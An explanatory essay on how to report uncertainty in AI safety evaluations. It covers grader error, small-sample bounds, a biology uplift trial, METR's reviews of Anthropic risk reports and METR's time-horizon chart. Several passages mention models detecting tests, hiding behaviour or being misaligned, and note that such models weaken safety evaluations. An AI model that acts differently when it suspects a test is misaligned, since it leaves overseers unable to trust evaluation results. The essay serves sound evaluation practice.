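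Passing two tests is much stronger evidence of safety than passing one only if the tests' errors are independent. For example, 20 of 100 models might be dangerous, and each test might catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the errors are independent, only about 1% of the models that pass both tests are dangerous. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models can detect any test, the share stays above 5%.

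An evaluation's misses can weaken several parts of an argument at once, which affects how much confidence to place in it. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning a model with goals its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four narrower claims, in each of which it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker claims into a stronger one is reasonable when they draw on separate evidence, and these partly do, since one concerns experience with earlier models and another tests of the current ones. But if both earlier and current models hid their behaviour from tests, both claims would be weaker for the same reason.

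### Errors made by an automated grader

An evaluation can produce thousands of answers, so developers often use another AI model to grade them. The grader has its own false alarms and misses, and they go straight into the headline figure:

```
measured rate = true rate × grader's sensitivity
              + (1 − true rate) × grader's false-alarm rate
```

In an invented case, a grader marks 30 of 1,000 answers as harmful. If it catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the equation gives a true rate of about 1.3%, less than half the measured 3%. If it instead wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, there may be no harmful answers, since those errors alone would produce 30 flags. Small grading errors matter more when harmful answers are rarer. An evaluator should have people check samples of both the flagged and the passed answers, and publish the corrected rate beside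 the raw one.

Quan and colleagues estimated how much one source of grading error affected their results. They gave each of 32 models 631 requests. A language model judge first decided whether each answer was a refusal. Software then checked whether the answer contained a biologically plausible protein, and whether that protein was likely to be toxic. A model's headline rate is the share of its answers that were not refusals and contained a plausible protein that was likely to be toxic. This rate ranged from zero to 50.7%. To estimate how the judge's mistakes affected it, the researchers used a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with random errors added. The mistakes changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

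That is good practice, but a careless summary could turn it into "accurate to within 1.5 points". The 1.5 points cover only errors by the judge of refusals. The 50.7% also has a margin of about 4 points from chance alone, because it is based on one answer to each of 631 requests. The software that predicts toxicity can also be wrong, and adding a margin to the headline rate does not make a computer prediction a measurement of harm.

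The results also show that an evaluation's findings depend on what its grader looks for. Among the ten models that refused nothing, the headline rate ranged from zero to 24.4%. One model refused 42.3% of the requests and another refused none, yet about 24% of the answers from each passed all three stages. An evaluation that counted only refusals would have reported a large difference between the two.

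### What a clean run of tests can show

When a safety test finds no harmful answers, how much this shows depends on the number of prompts tested. Suppose a model has the same small probability p of giving a harmful answer to each prompt. The chance that it gives none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, because any higher value would make a result with no harmful answers even less likely.

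```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. That figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. But if users then sent a million similar prompts, the model might give as many as 10,000 harmful answers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million prompts without a harmful answer.

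The rule depends on assumptions that AI tests often break. The 300 prompts may be 30 basic requests, each written in ten versions. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. The prompts also have to resemble those that people will send. An attacker keeps trying prompts until one works, rather than choosing them at random, so a low average rate is weak evidence about whether a determined person would succeed.

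The rule also assumes that the grader detects every harmful answer. If it detects only a fraction s, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). A grader with a sensitivity of 17.5%, the figure from the protein study, would raise the bound for 300 prompts with no flagged answers from 1% to nearly 6%. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, adding more test prompts will not make the bound reliable for ordinary use.

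The rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples. Anthropic's large scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. For no misses in four trials, the rule of three puts the highest plausible miss rate at 75%, while the exact calculation gives 53%. So even on favourable assumptions, a method that misses half of all incidents could still have found all four. All four also came from security tests built by the same outside partner, so they are a poor sample of what else might be in the transcripts.

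### "No evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect"

A developer that has run no tests can truthfully say that it has "no evidence" its model is dangerous. The phrase is reassuring only if someone ran tests that would probably have found the danger if it existed. Health agencies' "no evidence" statements during COVID-19 had the same ambiguity.

The clearest AI example is the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The novices worked without guidance for eight weeks. The models had no safety classifiers switched on, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

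Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that reflects sampling error) from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to AI making them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed. It is accurate to report that the study found no significant difference, but not that AI does not help novices.

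The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Statisticians call this chance power. It works like the sensitivity of a test, so a study with 36% power misses a real effect almost two times out of three. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a doubling from such a low starting point would take well over 500 participants.

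Other results from the trial point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It would be just as wrong to announce that "AI makes novices 40% better at making viruses".

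The upper end of the interval for the core tasks is 2.62, so a fivefold increase in success looks unlikely for these participants, tasks and models. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an increase would be dangerous, which a regulator should decide before seeing the data. The trial is evidence that the models were below a regulatory limit of a fivefold increase, but it leaves open whether they were below a limit of a doubling.

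Even a larger trial would have measured only part of the problem. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the steps into one continuous project. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers themselves warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A fair summary for a general reader might be:

In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the main laboratory tasks. The trial was too small to show whether AI makes no difference or doubles novices' chances of completing them, but its results suggest a fivefold increase is unlikely. Newer AI models could give a different result.

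### How METR has reported doubtful passes

METR has several times agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while doubting some of the company's evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its Claude Opus 4.6 model and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the tests for misalignment were. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the tests, and they had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that they might have missed more.

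METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible, because evidence from real use holds even if the model can tell when it is being tested. But the record covers only a limited period, and it provides little evidence about rare situations or the next model.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was again to agree with Anthropic, this time about the company's models as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

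That doubt is more serious than a wide margin of error. If a method would produce a result of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the result should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The reassurance then comes entirely from the limits on what the models can do, and it will not last as those limits disappear. A briefing that says only "independent reviewers agreed that the risk was low" would omit that the reassurance depends on these limits, which is what a minister most needs to know for the next decision.

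A short summary can include both the criticism of a report's methodology and the agreement with its conclusion. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does this in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A slightly longer heading could have included the reason. A briefing should also mention how the review was conducted. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

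METR had access to extensive non-public data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. A report that uses "below the threshold" as shorthand for "low risk", or the reverse, will confuse readers when only one of them changes.

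METR's own testing is a good example of how to report an inconclusive result. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR said plainly that the tasks could not provide an upper limit and that it would need more hard ones. It then judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and listed the other evidence it had used, including trends from earlier models. This lets readers see that METR based its reassurance on a judgement of the wider evidence rather than on a passed test.

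### Wording for a pass and a flag

The templates below use invented figures, and the words in italics change with each evaluation. Both assume that between 20% and 60% of similar models have the capability. The template for a pass also assumes a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the template for a flag assumes that the test detects 80% of capable models. A technical appendix should state and justify these assumptions.

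For a pass:

> The model did not show that it could *carry out this task* when *our testers worked with it for two weeks*. If the test misses between *5% and 50%* of models that can do the task, then between *1 and 45* of every 100 models with this result would still be able to do it.

For a flag:

> The model reached the level at which we treat it as able to *carry out this task*. If the test wrongly flags *5% to 20%* of models that cannot do the task, then *50 to 96* of every 100 flagged models would be able to do it. We will therefore *keep extra safeguards in place until a second test is complete*.

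## Showing how wide the uncertainty is

A range such as "between 1 and 45 of every 100 models" shows readers that the answer is uncertain but not why, and the reason affects what they should do next. If the test was too small, someone can run a larger one. If experts disagree, a minister can ask them for their reasons. If the evidence is poor, surveying more experts of the same kind won't improve it.

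| Kind of uncertainty | What the reader wants to know | Format | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | How different could the result have been with another sample of people or tasks? | A range | In the laboratory trial with novices, success with AI was 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it |
| Disagreement | How far apart are the people or AI models making the estimate? | A spread of named estimates | For a catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5% |
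| Evidence quality | How good are the data and reasoning? | A graded label | "Very low: expert judgement, with no past cases" |

In expert surveys, a small sampling error is easy to mistake for good evidence. If a forecasting panel recruited ten times as many experts, the confidence interval around their average answer would shrink to about a third of its width. But the evidence behind their answers would be no better, because the new experts would not have seen an AI catastrophe either.

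A briefing on disagreement needs to say which group gave which estimate, because a range alone doesn't show how the estimates are grouped. If a briefing merged the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group from the adversarial collaboration into "between 0.12% and 20%", the result would look like a confidence interval, and many readers would guess that the truth is probably near the middle. The midpoint is about 10%, which neither group gave as its estimate.

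### What health research found about ranges and labels

Ranges can make people more worried. In *Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates*, Han, Klein and colleagues (2011) gave 240 adults a hypothetical personal risk of bowel cancer, either as a single figure or with a confidence interval. People who saw the interval worried more, especially when it appeared as text rather than as a picture. In a follow-up experiment with more elaborate text and pictures, both formats had similar effects, so pictures don't reliably prevent the worry. Ranges may also slightly reduce trust in the speaker.

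People also differ in whether they think the middle values of a range are the most likely, as Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found in *At Home on the Range?* (2015). Giving a best estimate with the range made people more likely to favour the middle values, and simple graphics made their interpretations more alike. A writer should therefore give a best estimate if the middle values are more likely, and leave it out if the range only marks the limits of some assumptions, as in "between 1 and 45".

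Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for faults such as a small sample or a poor match with the question. On a similar scale, the trial with novices would start at high, then drop because it was too small and tested models from mid-2025. A forecast of AI catastrophe would start at very low.

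Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested labels for the quality of evidence in *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information about COVID-19*. In two experiments, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. Some versions labeled the evidence as high or low quality, and others had no label. People who read "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective, though both differences were small. Those who saw no label responded much like those who read "high".

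This is the closest thing to a test of Gold and Valentine's worry that listeners assume an expert's number rests on solid evidence. It concerned a health measure during a pandemic, so applying it to AI is an inference. But if it holds for AI, readers who aren't given the label will tend to assume that the evidence is good.

### The climate panel's two scales

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system for reporting probability separately from the quality of the evidence. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no numbers. Authors choose a confidence level based on how much good evidence there is, how consistent it is, and how much experts agree.

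The panel's 2021 report uses both scales in one sentence about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C and "high confidence". "Likely" means the range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, and "high confidence" means the panel considers the evidence for that range strong.

AI forecasts need the same separation, because two small probabilities can rest on very different evidence. The expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, and new research could easily change that estimate by a factor of ten. New research should barely change the estimated chance of a large asteroid impact, which doesn't depend on judgement alone. A minister who sees only the two percentages might wrongly treat both as settled.

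The IPCC's wording would not suit AI briefings without changes. Lay readers often misinterpret its likelihood phrases, so the probability should be a number. A hurried reader could also take "low confidence" to mean that the event is unlikely. "Weak evidence" is safer because it can only describe the evidence. It would also help to report agreement separately, since experts can agree with one another and still have very little to go on:

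> The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The evidence for this figure is very weak, and experts disagree widely.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes replacing the single probability with measures of how strongly the evidence supports an outcome and how strongly it rules that outcome out. The method, Dempster–Shafer theory, is an established alternative to probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

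Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Question about the next roll | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (belief) | One side certainly has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| Could it be a star? (plausibility) | Only two sides certainly do not | 4/6, or 67% |
| How much is unknown? (ignorance) | Three sides are hidden | 3/6, or 50% |
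| How likely is a star? (probability) | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3, or 33% |

Someone who hears only "33%" cannot tell whether it describes this die or one with two stars and four blanks, all visible. Only the estimate for this die could change, because some of its sides are still hidden.

For AI, Lohn takes a study in which sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. The two groups could have exactly the same belief. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, for and against, and ignoring what is unknown:

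```
                Evidence for   Evidence against   Unknown   Probability
Sceptics          0.0005           0.4995          0.5         0.001
Concerned         0.0005           0.0015          0.998       0.25
```

In this version, both groups see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics also see considerable evidence against it, while the concerned group sees almost none and thinks nearly everything is unknown. The plausibility of catastrophe is about 50% for the sceptics and 99.9% for the concerned group. The two groups should therefore be arguing about the reasons to expect safety, but comparing 0.1% with 25% would not reveal this.

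The example also shows how easily a probability can change. Suppose a new finding raised the evidence for catastrophe from 0.0005 to 0.0015 in both rows and reduced the unknown part by the same amount. The concerned group's probability would double to 50%, but the sceptics' would rise only to 0.3%.

However, Lohn chose these numbers to show that the pattern is possible and did not get them from the experts. Lohn also notes that the groups' stated reasons suggest their beliefs did differ. The probabilities also depend on how the calculation treats ignorance. If half of the unknown part counted towards catastrophe, the sceptics' probability would be 25% and the concerned group's 50%, so a 250-fold disagreement would shrink to a twofold one.

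Combining experts' estimates causes a similar problem. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence of safety, it falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

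Lohn expects lay readers to find "belief" and "plausibility" easy because people already use both words, but reports no test with lay readers, so the paper doesn't show whether they would understand two numbers better than one. Familiar words could just as easily mislead them. In everyday English, "belief" means what someone thinks, with or without evidence, and a "plausible" outcome often means a fairly likely one. If a newspaper reported that experts consider catastrophe "99.9% plausible", most readers would probably think it was nearly certain. Lohn also suggests that alarmingly large plausibility numbers may motivate stronger policy, which is a reason for caution if the aim is to inform.

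Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The two questions about evidence underlie the method and are more useful to a briefing writer than its numbers. An expert can answer both in plain sentences. The die would be a good illustration in a spoken briefing, but writers should wait to publish belief and plausibility as percentages until someone has tested them on the intended readers.

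### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's well-known chart of AI progress shows why a correct range is not enough. The height of each point is an AI model's "50% time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours.

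METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates success to human time:

```
log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log2(t)
```

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects how capable the AI is, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Adding 1 to the exponent α/β doubles the horizon, so modest errors in the curve become large errors in the horizon.

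In the paper that introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers put the best model's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's models then pushed the chart towards its limits:

| Model | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
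| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | About 5 to 66 hours |

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its tasks, refitting the curve each time and keeping the middle 95% of the estimates. The intervals show how much the score depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

To find the point where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 failed few. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a random sample leaves out the tasks it failed, the curve barely drops, and the estimated halfway point is far beyond the longest task. That task takes people only about 30 hours, so the 66 hours at the top of the interval is an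 extrapolation to work that METR never tested.

METR's Joel Becker said in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. He remembered the estimate as 14 and a half hours, perhaps because METR had corrected a mistake in its analysis in early March. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour.

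The two models' intervals overlap between about 5 and 20 hours, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was no better than its predecessor. Both models attempted much the same tasks, and the same ones tend to be hard for both, so an unusual selection of tasks shifts both scores in the same direction. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than you would expect from the separate intervals. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better, but that nobody could tell how much better or whether progress had really sped up.

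### What people thought the chart showed

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, published a list of the chart's limitations because people kept overstating its precision and drawing unsupported conclusions from it. The table combines the main points from Kwa's list, written for METR, with those from METR's FAQ.

| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| A 5-hour horizon means that the AI can work alone for 5 hours | It means that the AI has an even chance on tasks that take a person 5 hours. The AI usually finishes much faster |
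| The score is exact | Kwa had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours |
| It applies to all work | The tasks are mostly software. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter |
| People can hand over any shorter task | Half of attempts at the horizon fail, and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more |
| An 8-hour horizon means that AI can do a day of anyone's job | The tasks are self-contained and suit a newcomer. Most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people |
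| Doubling the horizon doubles how much work AI can automate | The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix |

The misreading about working alone is the most serious because it confuses what is being measured. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, but "time horizon" sounds like how long the AI can keep working. A confidence interval doesn't correct this. Someone who thinks Opus 4.6 can work unsupervised for 12 hours will conclude from the interval that it might manage anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

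"50%" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the AI always solves half of the tasks of that length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR explains that the truth is in between. On tasks of about two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for someone deciding what to delegate than a 50% chance on every task, provided they can learn which tasks the model handles reliably.

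### Growth rates and individual scores

METR's interval covers the choice of tasks but treats the human times as exact, though many are not. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

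*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), adds the missing uncertainty. Allowing for random error in the human completion times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error could matter more, because if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, enough to turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

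But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's score is wrong by that factor too, and the ratio between an old model's score and a new one's stays the same. Errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for harder tasks. Kwa relays a colleague's related concern that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

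Nguyen and Fithian changed the shape of the curve but kept the human times. Their version better predicted success on tasks they held back, and it moved some scores outside METR's published intervals, mainly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. They did not test the growth rate, and say only that they do not challenge the exponential trend.

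In January, METR (2026) also re-estimated the scores of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new scores fell within the old intervals. This supports the intervals as a measure of sampling error, but it does little to test for faults that both sets of tasks share, such as using tidy problems that a computer can mark.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, partly addresses this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them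 useful.

The same article says that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, whereas the original paper gave seven. Recent growth does seem to have been faster, since Kwa's estimate of a roughly sixfold rise in nine months implies a doubling about every three and a half months. Even a well-supported growth rate should be reported with the dates it covers, because doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8.

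### A better label, axis and caption

"Time horizon" should not have been the public name. A label such as "length of software task that AI completes half the time (in human working hours)" is clumsy, but it includes the unit, the type of work and the success rate. It would also still make sense in a screenshot without the explanatory page.

The axis is harder to get right. METR's chart can use a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. That suits a trend that runs from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but it makes the uncertainty look smaller. The interval from 5 to 66 hours would occupy about a quarter of the height between those two models. On an ordinary scale, the interval would be five times as tall as the estimate's height above zero. A chart for the public could keep the logarithmic scale for the trend and print the newest model's interval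 in hours beside its point. Lee found the interval by hovering over the point, which newspaper readers can't do with a printed image.

The chart should also have marked the longest time the test can measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By then, the estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval reaching far above that limit, had been public for more than two months. Shading everything above 16 hours from the beginning would have warned readers before any model reached that range. For models close to the limit, a count such as "It solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once" may be more informative than a score, because it doesn't require fitting a curve or extrapolating.

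The caption should correct the likeliest misreading and explain what the interval leaves out. For Opus 4.6, it might have read:

> This chart shows how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before an AI model fails half the time. It does not show how long the AI can work alone. Our best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but with a different selection of tasks it could be from 5 to 66 hours. That range does not include errors in measuring how long people take. Our evidence is good for the overall trend since 2019 but weak for any score above 16 hours. AI may do much worse at other kinds of work.

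## Deciding how openly to admit uncertainty

A press officer who sees that caption will probably want to cut the last three sentences. The usual fear is that people who hear about doubts will trust the speaker less and stop following their advice. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, imagine a voter asking, "Why should we follow rules based on predictions that might be wrong?" An AI developer might fear that a caveat will turn a reassuring test result into an alarming headline. A safety institute might fear that ministers will ignore a warning if the institute admits the warning could be wrong.

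Most experiments that test this fear used messages about COVID-19. Some measured trust right after people read a message. A few then told people that the evidence had changed and measured trust again. These few are more relevant to AI because estimates of AI risk change often.

### The immediate cost

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from spring 2020 in which 10,519 people in 12 countries read a short text about COVID-19. The text stated that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" about the percentage and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

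| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the people who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.12 | 4.48 |
| Figure with a range | 3.98 | 4.42 |
| Figure with a vague statement of doubt | 3.86 | 4.35 |

Researchers usually report such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The range lowered trust in the number by a tiny amount (*d* = 0.10). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw no range would have more trust in the number about 53% of the time. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while the vague statement lowered trust in both the number (*d* = 0.18) and the source (*d* = 0.09).

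Slightly lower trust in the number may be appropriate, since a figure that could be anywhere from 10% to 34% deserves less trust than an exact 17%. Readers who respond this way have understood the message. Lower trust in the source is more worrying, and only the vague statement caused it. The vague statement also made the figure seem more uncertain than the wide range of 10% to 34% did, perhaps because readers who don't know how far off a number might be imagine a larger error.

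Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues had already found much the same pattern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which covered topics such as immigration and climate change and included an experiment on the BBC News website. Expressing uncertainty in words reduced trust more than giving a numerical range. Kerr and colleagues put the effect of words on trust in the number at *d* = 0.55 in that earlier work, three times what they found themselves. One possible reason is that people in early 2020 already expected experts to be unsure about the virus. If so, the COVID-19 experiments may understate how much admitting uncertainty about AI would reduce trust, at least among audiences who expect a test to give a clear answer.

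*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect. Of the 28, 23 found no significant effect. A small loss of trust could still exist, but a large and general one would have shown up. One exception, mentioned by Kerr and colleagues, is an experiment by Kreps and Kriner in which a large range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. This is relevant because AI ranges are often very wide, like the 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

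Communicators fear that admitting uncertainty will not only reduce trust but also stop people from acting on advice. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* tested this second fear with 2,097 people in Britain in January 2021. Some saw a table of a vaccine's benefits and harms, including the fact that about 90% of younger adults had pain where the needle went in. Others read different material about the vaccines, and a control group read nothing. None of the texts significantly changed people's willingness to be vaccinated. Of those who saw the table, 84.4% would have accepted a vaccine, compared with 86.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The table raised people's estimates of how common mild side effects were from about 18% to 27%, but it didn't make them more concerned about side effects. People who saw it also felt better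 informed.

That experiment varied how much people learned, so it tests openness in general more than admissions of doubt. A second experiment in the same study tested admissions of doubt more directly. It gave 2,217 people messages with no caution, some caution or a lot of caution about how well the vaccines worked. Willingness to be vaccinated again didn't differ significantly, but the longer message without caution made the vaccines seem more effective than the cautious versions did, by about *d* = 0.3.

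### Doubts that cost more

Speakers can be unsure because they lack data, a measurement is imprecise or experts disagree. Disagreement damages credibility the most. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and traced most of the negative effects to disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting disagreement slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12).

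This is a problem for anyone who presents forecasts of AI catastrophe, because experts disagree about them. Leaving the disagreement out would mislead a minister, so the communicator has to include it and accept the loss of credibility. It helps to also say what the experts agree on. METR and Anthropic, for instance, disagreed about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment but agreed that the current risk was low. A briefing that reported only the dispute would give a false picture and lose credibility unnecessarily.

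As in the experiments on eye protection, labelling information as based on low-quality evidence reduced trust among the 6,489 people in *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, and it also reduced their use of the information. Labelling a forecast "very weak evidence" will probably have the same effects, which is appropriate because the label is meant to stop people from relying on the forecast too much.

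The average effect also hides differences between readers. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 1,600 Americans. They asked participants for their views on vaccine safety or extreme weather, then gave them evidence that either fitted or contradicted those views, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty raised trust in the message and its source when the evidence contradicted people's views, but lowered it when the evidence fitted them. These effects roughly cancel out in a mixed audience, which may be one reason so many studies find no effect.

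Van der Bles and colleagues had not found that the effect of admitting uncertainty depended on readers' prior beliefs. The later researchers suggest that the earlier messages may not have been controversial enough to reveal this, and AI risk is controversial. If the newer result applies to AI, which these studies did not test, a developer that reports a low risk and admits doubt would gain trust among people who think AI is dangerous and lose some among people who think it is safe. Someone who warns of extinction and admits doubt would gain trust among sceptics, so admitting doubt would help most with the readers who are hardest to convince.

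Admitting uncertainty may also mean that fewer people see the message. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that people share posts about science less when the posts express uncertainty. An estimate with its caveat removed could be shared more widely than the original, which is another reason to put the caveat in the same sentence as the number.

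### What happens when the evidence changes

Three studies measured the disadvantage of making a confident statement that turns out to be wrong. They gave people a message about a vaccine, then worse news about it.

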